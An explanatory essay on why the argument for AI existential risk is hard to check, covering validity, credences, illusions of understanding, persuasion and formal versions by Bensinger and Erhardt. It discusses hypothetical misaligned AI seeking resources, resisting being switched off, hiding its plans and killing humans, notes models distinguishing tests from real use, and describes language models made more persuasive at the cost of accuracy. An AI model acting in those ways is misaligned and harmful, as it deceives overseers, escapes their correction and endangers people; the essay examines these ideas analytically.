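# Why the argument for AI existential risk is hard to check: understanding an argument and judging its premises

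## The argument, and what it takes to check it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Many thinkers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. They worry that a system, or a group of systems, could pursue bad aims and succeed despite human resistance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and guided by more than a hundred experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

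Informed people disagree about how large the risk is. The main argument for it is short enough for a newcomer to repeat after one hearing, but they may still not know whether to believe it.

### The four steps

A compact version appears in *The Basic Case For Doom*, an essay that a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog posted to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He thinks that earlier writing, much of it by the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hid a simple argument behind parables and philosophical asides. In slightly altered wording, his four steps are:

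1. Humans will build superintelligent AI.
2. It will be an agent: it will have long-term goals and try to achieve them.
3. Humans will fail to align it, which means that they will fail to give it the goals they want it to have.
4. A misaligned agent will kill everyone, or do something similarly bad.

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The author cites the speed of recent progress as evidence that one is coming. He regards GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as useless, and its successor GPT-5, released only a few years later, as knowing more than any person alive. He asks what would justify extreme confidence that decades of further work will not produce another jump of that size.

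To have "goals" in the second step, a system only has to be able to plan over a long period towards some aim. The author sets aside whether it must be conscious to want anything. He expects such systems mostly for commercial reasons, because deploying something very intelligent that aims at a result is often a good way to get that result. Companies already build research tools that draw up a plan and carry it out on the internet, and cars that choose a route and revise it on the way.

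A misaligned system has goals or behaviour that differ from what its makers intended. According to the author, nobody yet knows how to get a system much smarter than its makers to do what they want, and even slightly skewed goals could be catastrophic if a powerful system pursued them to the limit. He describes the current method as discouraging the system when it does things people dislike, and he allows that this might work.

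The last step relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Money is a familiar example, since it helps with almost anything a person might want. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably rivals for it. On this reasoning, a misaligned AI could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. It would also have to win, and here the argument's author points to chess, where the best humans no longer come close to the best programs. He is sceptical of any particular story about how the AI would kill people. He claims only that no one can be extremely confident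 that a far more intelligent system would find no way to do it.

Before he defends any of this, he asks the reader to consider whether any of the steps seems ridiculous, leaving aside the unwelcome consequences of believing them all. A step passes if the reader would not call it obviously false. He notes that even four steps at 50% each would leave about a 6% chance of the worst outcome. He concludes that the chance of AI killing everyone within a few decades is "non-trivial", though he would bet against it.

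A reader can judge in a few seconds, without any research, whether the argument sounds ridiculous, but finding out whether its steps are true takes more work.

### Understanding, checking the logic, judging the premises

Checking the argument requires understanding what its claims mean, seeing whether the conclusion follows from them, and judging whether they are true.

Understanding the argument is mostly a matter of settling what its words mean. One commenter under the essay asked whether "superintelligent" meant 10% smarter than a human or a hundred times smarter, whether the goals would be the system's own or ones that people gave it, and whether aligning it meant doing so exactly or partially. The author could answer these questions without doing any research, since he only has to say what he meant. But his answers affect how readers should judge the premises. The same commenter argued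 that any AI product people can use must already be aligned well enough to be usable, so engineers have partly solved the problem. Today's products do count against step three if "align" means "make good enough to use", but they are much weaker evidence if it means giving a system goals that stay safe when the system is far more capable than its makers.

Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines a premise as a statement that someone offers as evidence for a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument can therefore be valid even if its premises are false, as in the encyclopedia's example: all toasters are made of gold, and all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are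 time-travel devices.

The four steps go into the same sort of shape without much trouble. Call the future system S:

- S is superintelligent.
- S is an agent.
- S is misaligned.
- Every misaligned, superintelligent agent brings about a catastrophe.
- Therefore S brings about a catastrophe.

If the first four lines are true, the fifth must be too. The rewriting makes one small repair to the fourth step, which originally mentioned only an unaligned agent, although the author's defence of it plainly assumes a superintelligent one. As with the argument about toasters, readers can confirm that this version is valid without knowing anything about its subject, which here is computers.

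A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. Logic can show that an argument is valid, but not that its premises are true. Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, a chapter of a logic textbook, gives the example of whether protozoa are animals, which is a question for biology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an invalid or unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A critic who refuted step two would therefore have removed one reason for expecting a catastrophe, but would not have shown that AI is safe.

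The line between checking logic and judging premises is less clear in practice than in a textbook. The research group AI Impacts maintains a survey of arguments for AI existential risk, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, with a short verdict on several of them. One argument is that humans will lose control because AI will be so much faster and more competent than they are. AI Impacts concludes that this argument does not appear to be valid, on the grounds that people do not generally become disempowered by possessing software far superior to them. That is an observation about the world, and it counts against an unstated general rule that the argument relies on, something like "the far more competent party ends up in control". Adding the rule as a premise makes the argument valid, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is true.

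### Degrees of belief

So far the conclusion has been a flat prediction, but hardly anyone in this debate makes one. Bentham's Bulldog concludes only that there is a chance of catastrophe. In AI Impacts' three-premise version of the argument, some advanced systems will "very likely" be goal-oriented, their goals "may be bad", and they will "likely" have the power to achieve them against human will, so there is "some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare. AI Impacts also refers on the same page to a balance of evidence, which suggests a cumulative case more than a deduction.

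Philosophers state such views exactly by using credences, which are how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Bentham's Bulldog gives rough credences: 0.5 for superintelligence within the next decade, 0.6 for its being an agent, 0.3 for the failure to align it and 0.7 for the catastrophe. He warns against taking the figures too literally.

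The 0.7 makes sense only as a conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. He does not think that AI has a 70% chance of killing everyone. He thinks that it would have roughly that chance if it were superintelligent, agentic and misaligned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula, in which P(S/T) stands for the probability of S given T:

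P(S/T) = P(S and T) / P(T)

If we take the first two steps for granted, a person might have a credence of 0.3 that the AI is misaligned and 0.21 that it is misaligned and causes a catastrophe. Their credence that it causes a catastrophe, given that it is misaligned, is then 0.21 / 0.3, or 0.7. In conversation, it is easy to confuse the 0.7 with the 0.21. *The Basic Case For Doom* does not say explicitly that its figures are conditional. But in another exchange on the subject, quoted in the critical reply *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Bentham’s Bulldog says he conditions each stage on the failure of the others. Even if people build agents and the agents are misaligned, he says, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies.

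Conditional credences also help locate a disagreement. Two people may both give step four a credence of 0.9 and still differ widely on the conclusion. In that case they disagree only about step three, because one expects alignment to succeed and the other does not.

### What judging step three involves

Step three takes about a minute to understand. A company tries to give a system certain goals, and the system ends up with different ones. Its role in the argument is just as easy to see, because step four applies only to misaligned agents.

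Whether step three is true is partly a question about machine learning, where engineers train a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand. A person judging it would want to know whether training gives a system the goals its developers intend or only behaviour that looks right while they are watching, and whether anyone could tell the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will not behave harmfully. It also says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Machine-learning experts therefore have no agreed measurement that would settle the question, though none of this establishes that alignment will fail.

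Those findings concern existing systems, but step three is about a superintelligence. The judge therefore also has to forecast when such a system will arrive and how far alignment research will have come by then. A method perfected in 2050 would come too late for a system built in 2035. On the timing, the report describes very different futures as plausible even for the few years to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

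Politics matters too, because humans can fail to align a system even when they have a working method. For example, the first company to build such a system might skip the method because it is slow or expensive. How likely that is depends on rivalry between firms, the law, and what governments are willing to enforce. The report describes competitive pressure on companies to invest less in reducing risk so that they can release products faster, governance that is slow to adapt, and risk management that remains largely voluntary. It also notes that developers keep much of what they know about their products private, so someone outside the company may lack the evidence an insider would start from.

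Step three is only one of the argument's four sentences, but it is hard to think of a profession whose members could judge all of it on their own expertise. An expert on neural networks has no special insight into how rival firms and governments will behave, and a political scientist cannot say whether a training method works.

### Two senses of "in real time"

Someone who complains that the argument is impossible to check in real time may mean that nobody can check it during a conversation or on a first reading. Or they may mean that nobody can check it before the events that would settle the question.

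*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) gives an idea of how hard it can be for a listener to understand an argument about AI risk. The study used several large language models to extract the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series with many scientists and technologists as guests. A typical chain had five premises, and the longest had fifteen. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise of the supporting argument unstated. That figure depends on the method, because the models supplied the missing premises on the assumption that the speaker's reasoning was meant to be coherent. Human coders validated the chains for a sample of only thirty speakers.

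One of the guests was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and a pessimist, who holds that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is. His argument has at least eight premises. One is that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. For this to support his conclusion, he also needs the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system bug-free indefinitely, but he left it out. A listener has a second or two to notice the gap before the conversation moves on. With a transcript and an afternoon, the same listener could find the missing premise and start asking whether it is true and whether safety requires bug-free software.

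More time of that sort does not help with the second sense. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable. They found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A reader can understand both positions completely, with every premise written out, and still have to wait to find out who is right.

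Governments are in the same position, with more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Step three is a difficult case because the most direct evidence on whether humans can align a superintelligence would come from one that had already been built.

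## Why finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is true

Since nobody has built a superintelligence, people's views on step three come mostly from arguments and from evidence about much weaker systems. Often they go by whether they find the argument convincing. They hear the four steps, each one makes sense, no objection comes to mind, and they accept the conclusion. Others accept a sceptic's reply in the same way. Finding an argument convincing is some evidence for its conclusion, but usually weaker evidence than it seems at the time, because people overrate how well they understand things and can find false arguments convincing too.

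### How well people judge their own understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on whether people know how well they understand everyday things. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same question, Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how each one works, with causal links between the steps. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

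People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't explain all of it. One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio.

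Readers could similarly overestimate their understanding of step three. They quickly learn what the step does in the argument, and can easily mistake that for knowing how training could produce a misaligned system or how engineers could prevent it. A reader who tried to write down the mechanism would notice the difference. This is an extrapolation, because the original experiments mostly concerned devices and natural phenomena. But Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* lists later studies that found the same overestimate for topics closer to AI risk, including political policies, economic and historical issues, and mental health disorders.

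The basic result has replicated well for devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it in three studies with 607 participants in total. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Based on the reported test statistic, ratings for the explained device fell by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations (of the individual changes), a fairly small effect.

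People also lowered their ratings for the five devices they had not explained. Across the study's three experiments, people who had tried to explain one thing reported knowing less about unrelated things. For example, after trying to explain how a zip works, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. This complicates the usual account that people discover particular gaps in their knowledge as they explain, because they may just become more modest in general.

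Some of the fall in ratings may have causes other than explaining. Wilson notes that people in the same study's control group, who only copied out a text, also lowered their ratings, though by less. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate themselves again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raise the possibility that people are judging different kinds of knowledge in the first and second ratings. So there is good evidence that people rate themselves lower after trying to explain a mechanism, but it is less certain how inaccurate their first ratings were.

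An early experiment on political policies found that people moderated their opinions when they noticed how little they could explain. Humiston reports in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* that later attempts have not consistently reproduced this finding.

People can also feel that they understand something because others understand it. In experiments that Wilson describes, participants rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena more highly after reading that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to obtain. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to find. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the same illusion may affect scientific thinking.

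### When clarity ends an inquiry

Someone who overrates their understanding may still discover the mistake if they keep investigating. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that the feeling of understanding is one reason people stop.

Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a rough way to decide when they have thought about one enough. The philosopher Nguyen proposes that they often go by how the question feels. They keep thinking if they are confused and move on if it seems clear. He does not think this is stupid or lazy, given how little time people have. But a question can seem clear to people who have it wrong, and if they have stopped thinking about it, they will not find their mistakes.

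Part of Nguyen's evidence comes from research on how easily people process an idea. People are more inclined to believe a statement if it is familiar or if they read it in a legible font. Nguyen cites an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that this ease is a useful guide to truth where true statements outnumber false ones. People can also learn to stop relying on it, but only if they find out when it has misled them. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall down. Moral questions have no such test, laypeople cannot run one on a complicated scientific or social claim, and even experts lack one for step three.

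Nguyen offers his idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. His two main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use, and he is especially interested in people who fake clarity on purpose. He allows that misleading clarity can also arise by accident, which is more relevant here because an honest and well-made argument can be much clearer than its subject. He says that when people come to understand something, they can suddenly sort cases, produce explanations and pass them on. Someone who has just learned about instrumental convergence can explain why an AI would seek money, stop people from switching it off and hide its plans. Another person can explain just as easily why none of that will happen, having just learned that a language model predicts the next word. Both will feel that they understand the matter, even though at least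 one of them must be wrong.

The opening test in *The Basic Case For Doom*, whether any step seems ridiculous, mostly picks up this kind of ease.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they were so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth like this several more times.

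Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other cranks. They were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky and all had seemingly overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now shows him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but will not change his mind.

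He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). He adopts it only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and mostly trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. But he thinks many people would be right to apply it more widely, because a clever talker could otherwise argue them into anything. Even the smartest people he knows take this attitude to some philosophical arguments, such as the simulation argument (that we may be living in a computer simulation). He has never heard a coherent refutation of it, and he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

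The argument about AI resembles his cases in that it reaches a startling conclusion by steps a newcomer cannot easily check, and skilled people have spent years refining both the argument and the replies to it. Unlike pseudohistory, however, it is not something the relevant experts agree is nonsense, so deferring to them gives less guidance than it did with Velikovsky.

### The size of the change

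Alexander says in passing that his attitude is the correct Bayesian one. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior, the credence he had before he heard the argument.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising credences in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, because the claim has 5 chances in 100 of being true and 95 of being false. The rule is then:

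new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the observation is that I have heard an argument for the claim and found it convincing:

likelihood ratio = P(I find it convincing / the claim is true) ÷ P(I find it convincing / the claim is false)

Suppose I find 90% of the arguments for true claims in some field convincing, and 60% of the arguments for false ones. Finding an argument convincing should then multiply my odds that its claim is true by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If I gave the claim a 5% chance beforehand, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, and my credence goes up to about 7%. Now suppose I get better at spotting bad arguments, so that only 10% of those for false claims convince me. The multiplier becomes 9, the odds become 9:19, and my credence should rise to about 32%.

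Imagine a thousand surprising claims, of which 50 are true, each with someone arguing for it. Suppose I find the arguments for 45 of the true claims and 570 of the false ones convincing. Then only 45 of the 615 convincing arguments, or about 7%, have a true conclusion. If I were convinced by the arguments for only 95 of the false claims, the share would rise to 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a ratio for arguments about AI risk. Alexander's refusal to change his view at all is right only when the ratio is exactly 1. Above that, a convincing argument should move people a little. But even a reader with a ratio of 9, which would be impressive in a difficult field, should still think that a claim they first gave a 5% chance is probably false.

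Both calculations depend on how often arguments for false claims convince the person. That is hard for the person to know, because a convincing argument for a false claim feels the same as a convincing argument for a true one.

### What wins people over

The Munk Debates, a series of public debates in Toronto, measure persuasion by polling the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. In June 2023, the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. That share was a few percentage points lower afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

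Four prominent researchers had therefore shifted the overall vote only slightly. Few people may have changed their minds, or many may have done so in opposite directions, mostly cancelling out. In either case, the result doesn't help us judge whether the motion is true, because the same small shift against it could have moved the audience away from the truth or towards it.

On political questions, researchers can check at least some of what a persuader says. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 participants on 707 political issues. The researchers also assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring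 arguments to the individual had less effect. The successful methods worked largely by getting the models to pack more information into their arguments. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

Most of us take many relevant facts as a sign that a speaker knows the subject, but in these experiments the methods that produced more facts also produced more errors. If someone has optimised an argument to persuade, its persuasiveness is weaker evidence that it is true. The experiments were not about AI risk, and they don't show that the models were arguing for false conclusions, because people can defend a true position with bad facts.

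This can happen without anyone being manipulative. In a LessWrong discussion of *Epistemic learned helplessness*, an early version of Alexander's essay posted under his pen name Yvain, one reader admitted that he would probably lose a debate to someone who believes the Earth is shrinking. He accepts plate tectonics but has never looked up the evidence, whereas the other person has studied it in order to attack it. Another reader pointed out that we rarely hear unorthodox ideas with weak arguments, because hardly anyone takes them up. The unorthodox ideas we do hear therefore tend to have arguments that look strong, whether or not the ideas are true.

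### Becoming harder to fool

A person's conviction is better evidence when they are harder to convince of false claims but still open to true ones, and the obvious way to become so is to gain expertise. Alexander says that bad medical theories that trace everything to some obscure chemical can sound very convincing to him unless he is an expert in that exact area of medicine. He is a doctor, so general medical training evidently was not enough. Expertise is less helpful for step three, which draws on several fields, because expertise in one does little to protect a person from bad arguments in the others.

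Even the relevant experts can all be wrong at once. A law student who had been researching the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States commented on *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else.

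More time to study an argument helps if people use it well. Alexander read at length about Velikovsky, and each new round of reading reversed his opinion. He made progress when he compared theories that could not all be true. If four incompatible accounts of the Flood all convince a reader, at least three of those accounts are wrong, and the reader has learned something about how likely a false argument is to convince them, which is the denominator of their likelihood ratio. Readers could run the same test on AI by reading the best case that catastrophe is nearly certain and the best case that it is nearly impossible, a few days apart, and writing down their credence after each. Anyone who finds both compelling has direct evidence of how reliable their own conviction is on this subject.

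Independent checks are better still, because they do not rely on the reader's sense of what is convincing. A check could be a prediction that comes true, an experiment, or an attempt by someone else to reproduce a result. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. If a convincing argument has a ratio of 1.5, and a successful test is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the two together have a ratio of 9 and raise a person's probability for the claim from 5% to 32%. Hearing the same argument on three podcasts does not multiply the ratio again, because any error in the argument is repeated each time.

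Before doctors trust an exciting new study, they wait for further studies and for reviews that combine them, and they have institutions to sift the results. Alexander once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that between half and nine-tenths of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore new studies because so many turn out to be wrong. For similar reasons, Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists use preregistration, in which they commit to a plan before they see the data, and formal modelling, in which they have to state their theory exactly. Either can expose a gap in a researcher's understanding that the researcher had not noticed.

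### Objections

People who follow Alexander's policy will reject some new ideas that are true. In the example with a thousand claims, someone who ignores every convincing argument avoids believing 570 false claims but also misses 45 true ones. Whether that is better than believing every convincing argument depends on what the claims are about, because missing one important truth may be worse than accepting many harmless errors.

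How likely I think a claim is also doesn't settle what I should do about it. If I think there is a 7% chance that a claim is true, I don't believe it, but I may still have good reason to look into it if it says that everyone could die. This matters for AI because Bentham's Bulldog asks readers to accept only a small probability, and the 6% in his example would be enough. Someone who started at 5% already more or less agrees with him, even if they refuse to let his argument move them at all. Refusing to be moved allows a person to dismiss the risk only if they had grounds for thinking it negligible before they heard the argument.

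A different objection is that somebody has to judge arguments on their merits, or nobody will ever correct a mistaken consensus. Alexander accepts this. He says that people who lack his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get everyone else to consider it. So he cannot be recommending this to everyone in every field. The policy makes sense for someone who knows they are bad at judging arguments on a subject, provided that others are better at it. That person still has to find those others, and decide what to do when they disagree or when mainly people who already accept an argument choose to study it.

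Several LessWrong readers thought Alexander had given up too soon. One argued that people should learn to filter good ideas from bad instead of refusing to engage, and another replied that most people, in most fields, should not trust themselves to do this. A third distinguished understanding an argument from merely being unable to counter it. He said he cannot help believing a valid argument he understands, but that accepting whatever one cannot counter invites manipulation.

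That distinction seems right to me in principle, but it is hard to apply, because the experiments on explanatory depth suggest that people often think they understand something when they don't. Trying to explain the argument without notes helps somewhat. It can reveal that a reader has not understood the argument, although a fluent explanation would not prove that the argument is sound.

The policy also has to apply to reassuring arguments, and in practice it often doesn't. Alexander says ordinary people defend themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds "weird", and he points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Human extinction by AI sounds weird in most offices but normal in a few. People who reject only what sounds weird will therefore keep the opinions of those around them and accept any argument for those opinions without checking it.

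Under Bayes' rule, the familiar side gets no such preference. Alexander found the rebuttals of Velikovsky as overwhelming as Velikovsky's own arguments, so his reaction to them was equally poor evidence, even though the rebuttals were correct. A reply to the case for AI risk that seems devastating should be discounted as much as the case itself. Suppose a reader starts at 5%, and the case for the risk has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which takes them to about 7%. An equally convincing reply divides the odds by 1.5 and returns them to 5%. A friend who started at 50% goes up to 60% and back down to 50%. Both have read both arguments and reasoned correctly, but they are still as far apart as they were before.

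## Premises left unsaid

The two friends at 5% and 50% have read the same arguments and still disagree. To find out why, they can look for a claim that one accepts and the other doesn't. Often neither has stated it. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. People use such arguments all the time because they leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

### How to supply a missing premise

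The argument "AI will be much more intelligent than humans, so humans will lose control" needs another premise to be valid. The quickest fix is to add "If AI will be much more intelligent than humans, then humans will lose control." But this works for any argument. "The Moon is made of rock, so AI is safe" becomes valid if we add "If the Moon is made of rock, then AI is safe." The added premise only restates the step from premise to conclusion, so anyone who doubted the step will doubt the premise for the same reasons.

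A more useful way to supply the missing premise is to state a general claim that people can check against other cases, such as "whoever is more intelligent ends up in control". In her 2022 counterarguments for AI Impacts, Katja Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. She also cites very rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of control over a country.

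The person who made the argument may answer that they meant something narrower, perhaps that an agent ends up in control if it can plan, invent and persuade far better than all its rivals put together. Elephants are no evidence against that claim. It is harder to test, because nobody has seen a clear case of such an agent, but at least the two sides now know which claim they disagree about. Anyone who supplies a missing premise has to choose how broad to make it, and they risk either refuting something the speaker never believed or making the premise so narrow that it only repeats the argument.

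### David Chalmers asks for the premises

In spring 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. According to *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (Erhardt, 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky responded by pointing Chalmers to lists of considerations. Chalmers replied that he could see plenty of those but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and he eventually suggested a formulation himself. Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other.

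Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also replied. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, begins by saying that people who expect ruin do not really do so because of a crisp deduction. They have updated on many lines of evidence, and different people have given weight to different ones. He then offered five premises anyway, so that readers could say which of them they wanted to discuss. They concern "STEM-level AGI", which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Slightly shortened, they are:

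1. As a strong default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and do not value human survival as an end.
2. As a strong default, they will not value human survival as an end.
3. As a strong default, developers will soon scale them up until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination will come first, then, given the first three premises, it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
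5. It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come first.

The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. Each of the first three premises includes the condition that no breakthrough has happened.

Premise 4 is the quick repair from the example about the Moon. It connects the other premises to the conclusion and adds no new claim about AI. Bensinger thinks it is fairly obvious, but he sees that a critic could accept three strong defaults and deny that they are jointly strong enough. If each held with a probability of 90% given the ones before it, all three would hold with a probability of about 73%, which many people would not call "very likely". He says he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation would make the first three premises harder to accept, because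 a reader would have to be surer of each of them, and nobody has stated how much surer.

The list still let commenters object to particular premises, as Bensinger wanted. One thought premise 1 was overstated. This commenter argued that an unaligned AGI would by default be indifferent to human survival, and would want to kill people only if it was confident that it could replace all the human activity that keeps it running. Whether it could do so is a substantive question about power stations, chip factories and supply chains, and premise 1 does not mention it. Another commenter noticed that the case for premise 3 assumes that thinking alone can give an AI a decisive lead in technology. The commenter thought that extra thinking brings diminishing returns, since inventors also need experiments.

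A third asked whether a STEM-level system has to match an average person, a one-in-a-hundred-thousand person, or all of humanity together. Bensinger suggested something like the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates, though he wasn't sure.

He also stated a premise that other versions of the argument often omit, which is that a wide variety of goals would give AI systems reason to kill everyone when they get the chance. This premise needs a separate argument because it doesn't follow from the weaker claim that AI systems with different goals would all want resources and survival. People who want money, for example, rarely conclude that they should rob a bank.

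### Erhardt's lines 4 to 9

Five days after Bensinger's post, Erhardt published a version in sixteen numbered lines, in the style that analytic philosophers prefer. He warned that not all the steps were deductively valid. He describes an AI's goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for those the AI prefers. He also mentions gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the training data.

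The main argument, lightly reworded, runs from line 4 to line 9:

- Line 4: Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
- Line 5: If so, an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one.
- Line 6: Therefore, an unreliable process will most likely give an AI a hostile utility function.
- Line 7: People will use gradient descent to give AIs their utility functions.
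- Line 8: Gradient descent is an unreliable process for doing this.
- Line 9: Therefore, people will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.

Line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5, and line 9 follows from lines 6, 7 and 8, as long as "unreliable" has the same meaning throughout.

"Unreliable" could mean "imperfect". A librarian who brings readers the book they asked for 19 times out of 20 is imperfect. Even if the library has a million books, and almost every one is wrong for a given request, the reader will most likely get the right one. In this sense of "unreliable", line 8 is easy to accept and line 5 is false.

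It could also mean "no better than chance". On that reading, line 5 is true, because a librarian who grabs a book blindfolded will almost certainly bring the wrong one. But line 8 becomes the very strong claim that training a system towards certain goals makes it no more likely to have them.

The count of possible goals in line 4 therefore settles nothing until someone adds a premise about how training selects among them. The relation is simple to write down:

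odds of a hostile goal = (number of hostile goals ÷ number of friendly goals) × (average chance of getting a particular hostile goal ÷ average chance of getting a particular friendly goal)

In the library, the wrong books outnumber the right one by 999,999 to 1. But the good librarian is about 19 million times as likely to bring the right book as any particular wrong one, so the odds of a wrong book are 1 to 19. For the blindfolded librarian, the second bracket equals 1, so the odds depend only on the number of wrong books. Line 4 concerns only the first bracket. To reach line 9, Erhardt needs the premise that training does not favour friendly goals by enough to make up for their rarity.

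He supports line 8 with an analogy. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, but people ended up with various proxy goals instead. He concludes that gradient descent, being similar, is unreliable too. This assumes, without saying so, that the two processes are similar in the respects that matter, and Erhardt himself put a question mark against the analogy. Even if the analogy holds, it mainly supports the weaker sense of "unreliable". A taste for sugar is a poor substitute for the goal of having descendants, but it is not a goal drawn at random, because it helped people survive for most of history.

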